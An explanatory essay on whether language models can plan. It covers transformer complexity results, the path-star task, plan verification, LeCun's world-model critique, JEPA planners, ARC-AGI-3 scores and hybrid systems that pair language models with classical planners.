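They proved the larger gains by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The model writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The hard part is knowing which symbol is on the current square, because the tape exists only as a record of past changes. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how the model can find out:

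1. It adds up all the past moves to get the machine's current position.
2. It looks back for the last time the machine was in that position.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The tokens therefore provide both memory and extra steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that *T* intermediate tokens are enough for a transformer to imitate any circuit with *T* gates. In one of its experiments, the answer was a number from 1 to 5, and transformers without intermediate tokens usually got about 20% of the answers right, no better than guessing.

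Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use a slightly modified architecture and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result showing that a transformer with ordinary attention and unlimited intermediate tokens can imitate any Turing machine. A model can also gain steps without writing anything by running its layers repeatedly, as the Sokoban networks did. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews proofs that such looped transformers can carry out polynomial-time computations too.

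A model that spends constant time on each token can still spend more time on an answer by writing more tokens. These proofs concern what the model computes from its own tokens, so they hold regardless of the prompt or training that led it to write them.

### Does the hardness of planning single out transformers?

With polynomially many tokens, a transformer can answer only questions in P. If P differs from PSPACE, it can't always decide whether a planning problem has a solution, but neither can any other program that runs in polynomial time. Bylander stresses that his results don't depend on the type of planner, including those that search, simply react or reuse old cases.

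Some planning problems have no short plan, so no algorithm can write out their plans in polynomial time, even if P equals PSPACE. The Tower of Hanoi is one example. Gupta and Nau show that Blocksworld can be another if the blocks differ in size, no block may go on a smaller one, and the table has limited room.

FF and people can plan despite this hardness, so it doesn't show that a system can't plan. Bylander similarly says that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. Every real planner solves some problems and fails on others, so it is more useful to ask which problems a given planner can solve.

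A complete planner would find a plan eventually, while a language model stops at its token limit. Sceptics could point to this difference, and it is real under the guarantee criterion, but in practice planners also run out of time and memory, as they did on many of Corrêa and colleagues' problems. The token limit is still a serious constraint. If a method needs *n*² intermediate tokens for a problem described in *n* tokens, the model has to write a million tokens for a 1,000-token problem. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is likely to be impractical.

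These theorems also can't explain the failures that started the debate. They describe what happens as problems grow without limit, but GPT-4 failed on problems with three to five blocks. A large enough transformer could store the answers to all problems of any fixed size. Complexity theory therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from stacking five blocks, and GPT-4's failures must come from what it had learned.

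### A path-finding task that defeats next-token training

A proof that a transformer can do something shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a very simple planning task to show how this can happen. The model receives a network of several separate paths leading out from one central point, along with the start and the goal, which is at the end of one of the paths. It has to write the path from the start to the goal.

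Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three paths from point 4:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model receives the nine links in these paths in a random order, such as 2–7, 4–5, 9–1, 4–8, 10–6, 1–3, 8–2, 4–9, 5–10. If the goal is 7, it must write 4, 8, 2, 7. The only decision is whether to go from 4 to 8, 9 or 5. A person can settle this by working backwards from 7 to 2, then to 8, then to 4.

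Ordinary training gives the model an easier way to predict most of the answer. At each position, the model gets all the correct earlier tokens and has to predict the next one. To predict 2 after 4, 8, it only has to find the link that begins with 8. It can predict 7 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, because the model relies on cues in the answer it is supposed to work out.

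Once the model has learned the cheat, only the first step can still teach it to look ahead. Learning from that step is hard because the model has to trace the whole path backwards to get it right, and a partly correct method does no better than guessing. If the method has four parts and the model could try ten possibilities for each, there are 10,000 combinations and no signal that the model is getting closer to the right one. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that the remaining problem is at least as hard as learning parity, which means telling whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is hard to learn for the same reason, since a rule that misses even one digit does no better than guessing.

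Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 of these networks each: a small transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three learned the training examples perfectly, but on new networks of the same shape they chose the right path only as often as guessing would, which is about half the time when there are two paths. When given a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, which confirmed that they were using the cheat.

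The same models learned the task when they had to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, so the architecture wasn't the obstacle. Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the correct earlier tokens during training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the network alone. By Frydenlund's count, this worked in 5 of 15 experiments.

### How general is this failure?

Frydenlund repeated the original experiment with 2 million training examples, and all 11 attempts failed for each number of paths from two to five. He then kept the links of each path together in the right order and put the start and goal before the network. Every attempt succeeded, with the same next-token training. Moving the start and goal to the front while keeping the links shuffled didn't help. Part of the difficulty was therefore that the shuffled list hid the structure of the network.

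He also trained models to predict only the first step after the start, so there was no cheat to learn, but they still failed. The cheat causes failure indirectly, by using up the training signal that could have taught the model to look ahead.

Other changes to training do help. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) finds that a two-layer transformer trained to predict two tokens at a time learns to reason backwards from the goal on a small version of the task. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that also learned to predict the order of later tokens solved the largest of four versions perfectly, while models trained only to predict the next token did poorly on all four. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores for several diffusion models,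 which can start from the goal because they can fill in an answer in any order.

Next-token training works on some path-finding tasks. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used it to train small models that learned to find most of the routes, although the start and goal never changed. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the path task a textbook adversarial example, meaning one designed to defeat this kind of training.

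The result partly supports the sceptics, because it shows that a model can reach a perfect score in training and produce fluent, rule-abiding paths on new networks without learning to choose between them. It applies less to reasoning models. If a model first writes that 7 comes after 2, 2 after 8 and 8 after 4, its answer no longer contains a difficult step. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that hard tasks can become learnable when the training text spells out the intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning also removes the cheat, because the model continues from its own tokens instead of the correct ones.

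The evidence is less direct for large models. Merrill and Sabharwal cite *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 study by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 tended to reason less well when a problem required a longer chain of dependent steps. A limit on depth could produce this pattern, but so could training that taught GPT-4 to handle only short chains.

### Can a transformer learn to check long plans?

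Checking a plan should be easier to learn than finding one. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* whether a transformer that has learned to check short plans can also check longer ones. Their transformers were given the starting situation, the plan and the goal, then output a one-token verdict with no intermediate tokens. The answer depends on how the domain's actions work.

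The answer is yes for domains that the researchers call well-formed, in which every effect of an action changes a fact from false to true or from true to false. The model can then work out whether a fact is true at any point by counting. It starts with 1 if the fact was true at the beginning and 0 if it wasn't, adds 1 for every action up to that point that makes it true, and subtracts 1 for every action that makes it false.

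Blocksworld, with the rules given earlier, meets this condition. In the three-block problem, C starts on A, so the count for "A is clear" is 0. Unstacking C raises it to 1, so the hand can pick up A in step 5. Picking up A lowers the count to 0, and stacking A on B returns it to 1. Transformers are good at this kind of counting because attention can take an average over the whole text, and the method works for a plan of any length. The answer is also yes for domains where actions never make facts false.

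Counting fails if actions can have no effect. In the Colors domain, a plan might add red balls to a bag twice and then remove all the red ones. Subtracting removals from additions gives 2 − 1 = 1, but the bag contains no red balls. The model has to find the last action that affected the red balls, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that some domains of this type fall outside what a transformer should learn to do for longer and longer plans. Domains in which an action's effect depends on the current state can be harder still. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, so the model must again compute parity, in this case whether the number of presses affecting each light is odd or even.

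Sarrof and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture to check plans of 11 to 100 actions, then tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high for the well-formed domains and for the one without negative effects. It fell as plans grew longer in the ordinary version of Colors, and it was no better than chance in Lights Out. The researchers then rewrote Lights Out to be well-formed by giving it a separate action for every combination of lights that a press could change, which meant eight actions for a corner light alone. The models checked the longer plans perfectly in this version. The puzzle is the same in both versions, so the failure came from how the rules were written.

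Many standard domains are of the favourable kind. For 70% of the domains in the 2023 planning competition's Learning Track, the problem generators produce only well-formed problems.

The theorems assume an idealised form of training that picks the simplest transformer that is right on all shorter inputs. Real training isn't guaranteed to do this, though the experimental results closely matched the predictions. The limits also apply only when the model gives its verdict immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. A model that wrote down the colours in each bag after every action wouldn't have to search the whole plan for the last relevant action.

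These results change how we should interpret the sceptics' experiments on self-checking, in which GPT-4 rejected nearly every valid plan in Mystery Blocksworld. Renaming the actions doesn't change what they do, so Mystery Blocksworld is as well-formed as the original, and a transformer could learn to check plans there by counting. GPT-4's failure was therefore due to GPT-4 and its training rather than to a limit of transformers.

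## Does planning require a world model and an objective to minimise?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a way to predict what their actions will do and an objective for judging the results, both of which a planner needs. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed another kind of system, and in November 2025 he left Meta to build it at his own company, AMI. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he told a Paris conference in July 2026 that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence.

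### Planning as minimising a cost

LeCun's design has six modules, as Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains, and three of them do most of the planning. The world model predicts the situation that an action will lead to. The cost module rates each predicted situation, and in lecture slides LeCun (2022) describes this rating as a level of "discomfort". The actor then looks for the actions with the lowest total cost:

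arg min over *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ of [*C*(*ŝ*₁) + *C*(*ŝ*₂) + … + *C*(*ŝ*ₖ)], where *ŝ*ₜ = Pred(*ŝ*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ).

Here *k* is the number of actions the system looks ahead, *a*ₜ is one of those actions, *ŝ*ₜ is the predicted situation after it, and *ŝ*₀ is the present situation. Pred is the world model and *C* is the cost. "Arg min" means the choice of actions that makes the sum in brackets smallest.

A language model computes P(next token | all the tokens so far) and picks a likely token. That expression has no term for a goal or for the situation that the token would bring about. In his slides, LeCun distinguishes a reactive mode, in which a system goes straight from a situation to an action, from a planning mode, which uses a world model and a cost. In later slides, LeCun (2023) treats reasoning, like planning, as minimising an "energy", a score that is low for good answers.

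Requiring an objective excludes very little. Any goal can be turned into an objective to minimise by assigning 0 to situations that meet it and 1 to all others, so even a planner that accepts any valid plan is minimising something. The world model is the stricter requirement. The planner FF meets it only because the user supplies the action rules in PDDL.

The formula also doesn't specify where the prediction and comparison take place. A reasoning model can do both in its intermediate tokens, even though it chooses each token because it is likely. So emitting likely tokens doesn't settle whether a model is planning. LeCun needs to show that models can't predict and compare well enough, and he has two arguments for this.

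### Do errors pile up?

In talks in 2023, LeCun argued that a system which writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere from which it can't recover. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct at the end is then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of staying correct. At 10,000 tokens, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000.

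The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on *e*, and LeCun's argument doesn't include a value for it. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps, which is about 17,000 tokens at a rough ten tokens per step. If *e* were 0.001, the chance of writing a plan that long without a fatal error would be about one in 30 million. For an even chance, *e* would have to be about 0.00004, so GPT-5's error rate on that plan was presumably far below 0.001.

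The formula also assumes that *e* is the same for every token and every problem. Suppose instead that a model makes no mistakes on nine problems out of ten, but misunderstands the tenth and has an error rate of 0.01 on it. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but it gets about 90% of its 1,000-token answers right instead of the 37% the formula predicts. The formula can also overestimate accuracy when the error rate rises with the size of the problem, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did with the height of the Tower of Hanoi.

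The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. If a model notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the formula becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. With *e* at 0.001, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | 1,000 tokens correct | 10,000 tokens correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing errors doesn't stop the decline, but a model that repairs 90% of its errors can write ten times as much before reaching the same risk. Whether a model can repair an error depends partly on the problem, since a Blocksworld plan can undo a bad move but a Sokoban plan can't always undo a bad push. The model can still try a fatal push in its intermediate tokens, detect the problem and leave that push out of the final plan.

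This only helps a model that can recognise its mistakes. GPT-4 often couldn't, so LeCun's argument describes the models of 2023 fairly well. But it doesn't establish a limit on all models that write token by token.

### Can a model trained on text predict what actions do?

LeCun's second argument, as Tech Times summarises it, is that next-word predictors learn no model of how physical events cause one another. If so, a language model could write out predictions about the effects of its actions, but the predictions would be unreliable.

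People use "world model" for many different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators among them, and notes that a world model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. For planning, it needs to capture what each action would change.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists named the squares where players had put their discs, but the model was never given the board or the rules. It learned to continue games with legal moves almost every time. Li and colleagues then trained probes that could read the contents of each square from the model's activations. When they edited the activations to change a disc's colour, the model's next moves fitted the altered board.

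Othello-GPT had therefore learned more than which moves tend to follow which. It must have learned something about the consequences of moves, because a single move can flip many discs and its representation of the board reflected those changes. But this was a representation of the current board. To plan, the model would also have to predict the boards that would result from moves nobody had made yet.

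In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a much less coherent world model in language models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models gave valid routes nearly every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map those routes implied, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that were physically impossible. A planner needs its map most when conditions change, and when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the share of valid routes dropped from nearly 100% to about 67%.

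Shibo Hao and colleagues (2023) tested prediction more directly in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. They had Meta's LLaMA-33B propose actions in Blocksworld and predict the state after each one, while an ordinary search program decided which possibilities to explore. Together they solved 64% of problems that needed two to six steps. The same model almost always failed when it wrote out its reasoning without the search. Its predictions were evidently good enough to guide the search program in a familiar domain with stated rules.

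### Must a capable agent have a world model?

These experiments each examined one system, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about every agent that is good enough at reaching goals with several steps. Their agent receives a goal and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. A failure rate of δ means that the agent's chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

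Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain next situation. By giving the agent goals and watching what it does, an outsider can calculate an estimate *P̂* with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is one half and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 24 percentage points of the truth with goals of up to 11 subgoals, and within about 7 points with goals of up to 101.

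The method is to offer the agent a choice. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time. The agent can press a red button, after which the door must open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or a blue button, after which it must open more than *k* times. An agent that always picks the likelier option presses blue when *k* is 6 or less and red when *k* is 7 or more. The point where it switches gives a rough estimate of how often the door opens, and using more pushes makes the estimate finer.

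The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of situations, rules that never change, and a way to get from any situation to any other. Blocksworld meets these conditions, but Sokoban doesn't, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes these last two assumptions for agents with a failure rate below one half.

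The theorem is consistent with the taxi result because getting to an address is a goal with one subgoal, and the theorem gives no useful bound for such goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Vafa and colleagues' models did well at the simple task but badly once there were detours, as one would expect of systems that had learned routes but not the map.

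The theorem has weaker implications for the debate about language models than the paper's title suggests. It assumes an agent that is competent at many goals, and part of the debate is whether language models are. Richens and colleagues also say that they prove only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

Cifuentes describes an agent that cannot tell any two situations apart, so after its first choice it can do no better than act at random. That first choice still reveals the probabilities in its environment. To make it, the agent has to know the odds and do some arithmetic, but it doesn't have to simulate a sequence of actions. The goals in the proof amount to bets on how often something will happen, so it is not very surprising that an agent that bets well knows the odds.

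The theorem is more useful as a guide to testing. Richens and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### Planners that learn from images

LeCun's alternative now exists in working systems, though they are small. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe one that follows his formula closely. LeCun is one of the researchers. It plans as follows:

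1. An encoder converts an image of the current scene and an image of the goal into two lists of numbers.
2. The planner generates 300 random sequences of actions, and a predictor estimates the list of numbers that each would lead to.
3. The cost of a sequence is ‖*ẑ* − *z*_goal‖², the squared distance between the predicted final list *ẑ* and the goal's list.
4. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, generates 300 more that resemble them, and repeats this up to 30 times.
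5. It carries out the resulting actions, takes a new image and plans again.

The predictor estimates the encoder's summary of the next image, which can leave out irrelevant detail, rather than the image itself. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training can fail if the encoder gives every image the same numbers, because the predictions would then be perfect but useless. Maes and colleagues prevent this by also training the encoder to spread its outputs out.

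This system clearly meets the process criterion for planning. In Push-T, a simulated task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into position, it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 92% and 78% for two similar systems. It has only 15 million weights and finishes a plan in under a second.

But the goals in the Push-T test were never more than 25 time steps away, and Maes and colleagues list short horizons as a limitation. Their robot-arm test used only one cube, so the tests had no interacting subgoals like those in the three-block problem. The search method is also not guaranteed to find the best plan.

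Besides a world model and an objective, a planner needs a good way to find actions that minimise the objective. In one comparison, *LeWorldModel* kept the world model and objective the same but replaced the search with stochastic gradient descent, a standard method that improves a single solution by small adjustments. The success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 26%.

Maes and colleagues warn that these systems also accumulate errors as plans get longer, because the predictor uses each prediction as the input for the next, much as a language model continues from its own tokens. To limit this, their system acts briefly, observes the result and makes a new plan. A language model that sees the results of its actions can do the same.

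Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried the approach on real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given images as goals, robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data picked up objects and put them somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. This is the kind of physical skill that LeCun says a system can't learn from text.

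Two papers from May 2026, both co-authored by LeCun, give mixed evidence on how well such systems model the world. According to Tech Times, the first proves that LeJEPA, a training method of this type, recovers the true variables behind its input, such as an object's position and speed. The proof requires strict conditions, including training data that explores the possible situations evenly. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the score for recovering the joint angles was about 0.95 out of 1 when the data came from even exploration, but never exceeded 0.5 when it came from an arm pursuing goals.

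The second paper tested how well several of these planners cope with changes. Tech Times reports that one of them succeeded on Push-T about 51% of the time under normal conditions. Changing the colour of the agent that pushes the block reduced the planner's success rate to about 12%, and changing the background colour reduced it to about 6%.

Changing a colour doesn't change the planning problem, and neither does renaming the actions in Blocksworld. The system's score still collapsed, even though it certainly compares predicted outcomes. The new colour presumably makes it misinterpret the scene, so it searches with bad predictions. We therefore can't use a language model's collapse on renamed problems to determine whether it searches.

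### When nobody explains the rules

PDDL problems state their rules and goals, but a player of ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games, has to discover both. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, a handful of actions and a series of levels that get harder. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblance to existing games. They kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level on their first encounter.

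The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight than early ones.

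When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, although it had rivalled the best classical planners on competition problems. Skill at planning with stated rules was not enough for games whose rules a model first had to discover.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that shows the game to a model and passes the model's actions back. This harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.4% and 7.8%, so most of the increase came within a few model generations.

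Better notes seem to explain part of Astra's result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. One note listed which mechanisms to extend and retract, in order, and by how much. Models could already carry notes forward in March, but Astra's were unusually precise. Its score also depended on how much it reasoned, ranging from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort.

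Training on similar games may have helped too. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. It tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games used for scoring unlike the public ones. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained Astra on.

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, called the Provider Adapter:

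| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The games and scoring were the same, but Astra could remember more. The Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action. The Provider Adapter keeps it, and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had argued for both changes in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the easier public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, the model had to work out the game again on every turn.

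OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the 99.9% as the maximum that the benchmark can measure. News coverage widely compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. The right figure for measuring progress since March is 62.7%. The 99.9% better reflects what Astra can do, because a reasoning model plans partly through its intermediate tokens, and discarding them after each move removes part of the system.

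The best evidence that Astra predicts consequences is how few actions it took. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A player that relied on trial and error would need many actions. To do better than people in an unfamiliar game, Astra must have worked out what many of its actions would do before taking them.

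In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find a route, handle combat and model the guards' patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. The world model here was readable software written by a language model. Astra used tools to get this result, but its notes from the Standard harness show that it also recorded rules and plans without such tools.

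LeCun can reply that Astra didn't learn this from text alone. Its training included reinforcement learning, which may have let it act in simulated environments and see the results. His claim about text would then stand, but it would no longer apply to leading reasoning models. He can also point out that the games are much simpler than the physical world. ARC Prize itself says that they have fixed, predictable rules and don't represent real-world complexity. A robot has to handle slipping objects and things it can't see, and Astra's scores on a grid of coloured cells are poor evidence of how well it would do that.

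## What do language models add when other software does the search?

Kambhampati and colleagues claim that language models can't plan but can help other software plan. This help ranges from translating a user's request into PDDL to writing part of the planner.

### Translating a problem into PDDL

Few people can write PDDL, and most classical planners accept nothing else. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, got around this by using GPT-4 as a translator:

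1. GPT-4 reads a problem in English and writes the PDDL file that lists its objects, starting state and goal.
2. The classical planner Fast Downward searches for a plan.
3. GPT-4 translates the plan back into English.

A human expert supplies the other PDDL file, which contains the action rules. The prompt also includes one example problem and its translation, in which "b5 is on top of b3" becomes `(on b5 b3)`. When Liu and colleagues left out the example, GPT-4 omitted the fact that the bottom block was on the table and added a made-up fact called `empty`. The planner solved no problems without the example.

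Liu and colleagues tested the system on 20 problems in each of seven domains, and with the example it did far better than GPT-4 alone. Counting any valid plan as a solution, GPT-4 alone never solved more than 60% of the problems in a domain, while the system solved at least 85% in five of the seven. The system failed on every problem in Floortile, where GPT-4 left out facts such as which tiles were connected, so the planner received unsolvable problems.

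The planner could also find better plans than GPT-4 did on its own. In a demonstration, a home robot had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. In GPT-4's plan, the robot took the bottle to the pantry and then went back for the can, at a total cost of 31. In the planner's version, it dealt with the can on the way, at a total cost of 22.

A missing fact often makes a problem unsolvable, which alerts the user. Other errors would be harder to notice. One of Liu and colleagues' problems has three goals: b1 on b2, b3 on b5, and b4 on b1. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model reversed the second goal and wrote `(on b5 b3)`. The planner would still return a plan, but it would end with b5 on b3. Every action in the plan would be possible, and it would pass a validator such as VAL, which would check it against the same faulty file. The planner guarantees only that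 the plan solves the problem in the file, so someone would have to compare the file with the original request to find the error.

### Does a strong model still need the planner?

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, automated the whole process, including the action rules. A model writes both PDDL files and a planner tries to solve the problem. The model then reads the planner's and validator's messages and chooses how to repair the files, for example by fixing the syntax or adding a missing constraint. It can do this up to four times. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and a later revision tests newer models on four sets of PlanBench problems:

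| Success rate | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner made an enormous difference to GPT-5.4 and almost none to Gemini 3 Flash, which solved nearly everything unaided, even with misleading names.

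The scores are less precise than they look. GPT-5-mini, a smaller language model, judged each plan by comparing it with a reference answer. When La Malfa and colleagues had it judge the same answers three times, GPT-5.4's unaided scores on these sets varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. GPT-5-mini might also have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference. But it accepted about 97% of Gemini's unaided plans, so such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

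Translating a problem into PDDL for a planner can also lower a model's success rate. On Sokoban corridors of 90 to 100 squares, adding the planner cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%, but raised GPT-5-mini's from about 13% to 34%. GPT-5.4 did no better with a planner at scheduling meetings and trips, which mostly requires satisfying constraints. A planner helps only if writing an accurate PDDL description is easier for the model than solving the problem.

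### Drafting the action rules

Writing the rules of a new domain usually takes an expert. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 draft each action's preconditions and effects. PDDL validators and people then pointed out errors. For people who couldn't read PDDL, GPT-4 described the rules in English and translated their corrections into PDDL. A classical planner then used the corrected rules.

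GPT-4 drafted more than 40 actions in this way for two competition domains and a household domain. Planners then used the corrected versions to solve 48 difficult tasks. A person has to correct the rules only once per domain instead of inspecting every plan. The 48 solutions don't show how well GPT-4's drafts would have worked without the corrections.

The corrections matter because a rule can be valid PDDL and still be false. Suppose a draft of Blocksworld's "pick-up" action omitted the effect that the hand is no longer empty. In the three-block problem from the beginning, a planner could then pick up B, unstack C while still holding B, put C down, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. This plan has six actions, the same number as the correct plan, and VAL would accept it under the faulty rules, even though a real hand can't lift C while holding B.

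### Proposing plans for critics to check

Kambhampati and colleagues consider translation too small a role. If the model only translates, the system can solve only problems that PDDL can express and the planner can handle. In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes the plans:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a plan.
2. A converter, which may also be a language model, puts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
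3. Hard critics check that the plan is correct. VAL can do this for a PDDL problem, and other programs might check a budget or a timetable. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge style and preferences.
4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system can return it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

A critic may only reject the plan, or it may name one error, list every error or suggest a repair. The critics make the system sound only if their rules are accurate and cover everything that matters. They can't make it complete, because the model may never propose a valid plan.

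With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. The loop's success depends on the model, as a rough calculation shows. GPT-4 solved about 35% of ordinary Blocksworld problems in one attempt. If every attempt at every problem had that chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 1 − 0.65¹⁵ of the problems, or more than 99%. For Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved about 4% after seeing an example, the same calculation gives roughly 48%. The actual success rates were much lower, so GPT-4 must have had almost no chance of solving some problems, even with repeated feedback.

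Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. They see more use for LLM-Modulo on problems that planners can't handle, since it is easier to write several separate checks than a planner that handles everything at once. Their example is a travel-planning benchmark on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had satisfied only 0.7% of requests with the best prompting methods. With critics and up to ten rounds, they report about six times the baseline, which still leaves the great majority of requests unsatisfied. They also found that language models could write the code for some of the hard critics, though the guarantee then depends on that code being correct.

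Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, object that methods based on outside feedback need a lot of computation and careful design. They report that an improved prompting method let language models outperform earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks without outside help. This avoids the work of building critics, but without them nothing stops the system from returning an invalid plan.

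### Writing the heuristic

A model can also do its work before anyone has a problem to solve. In an earlier study than their comparison of models with planners, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had models write heuristics in the programming language Python:

1. The prompt describes a domain in PDDL and includes two sample problems, along with heuristics for two other domains.
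2. The model answers the same prompt 25 times, which gives 25 candidate heuristics.
3. A simple planner tries each candidate on 99 training problems.
4. The planner uses the candidate that solved the most for every new problem in the domain, without calling the model again.

The planner always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. It applies the action rules itself, so a bad heuristic can slow the search but can't make it return an invalid plan. A mistake in the heuristic is therefore much less dangerous than a mistake in translating the problem.

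DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Spanner accounts for a shortage of spanners, which heuristics like FF's do not. It assigns each loose nut the nearest spanner still available, sums the distances, and adds a large penalty if a nut has no spanner left.

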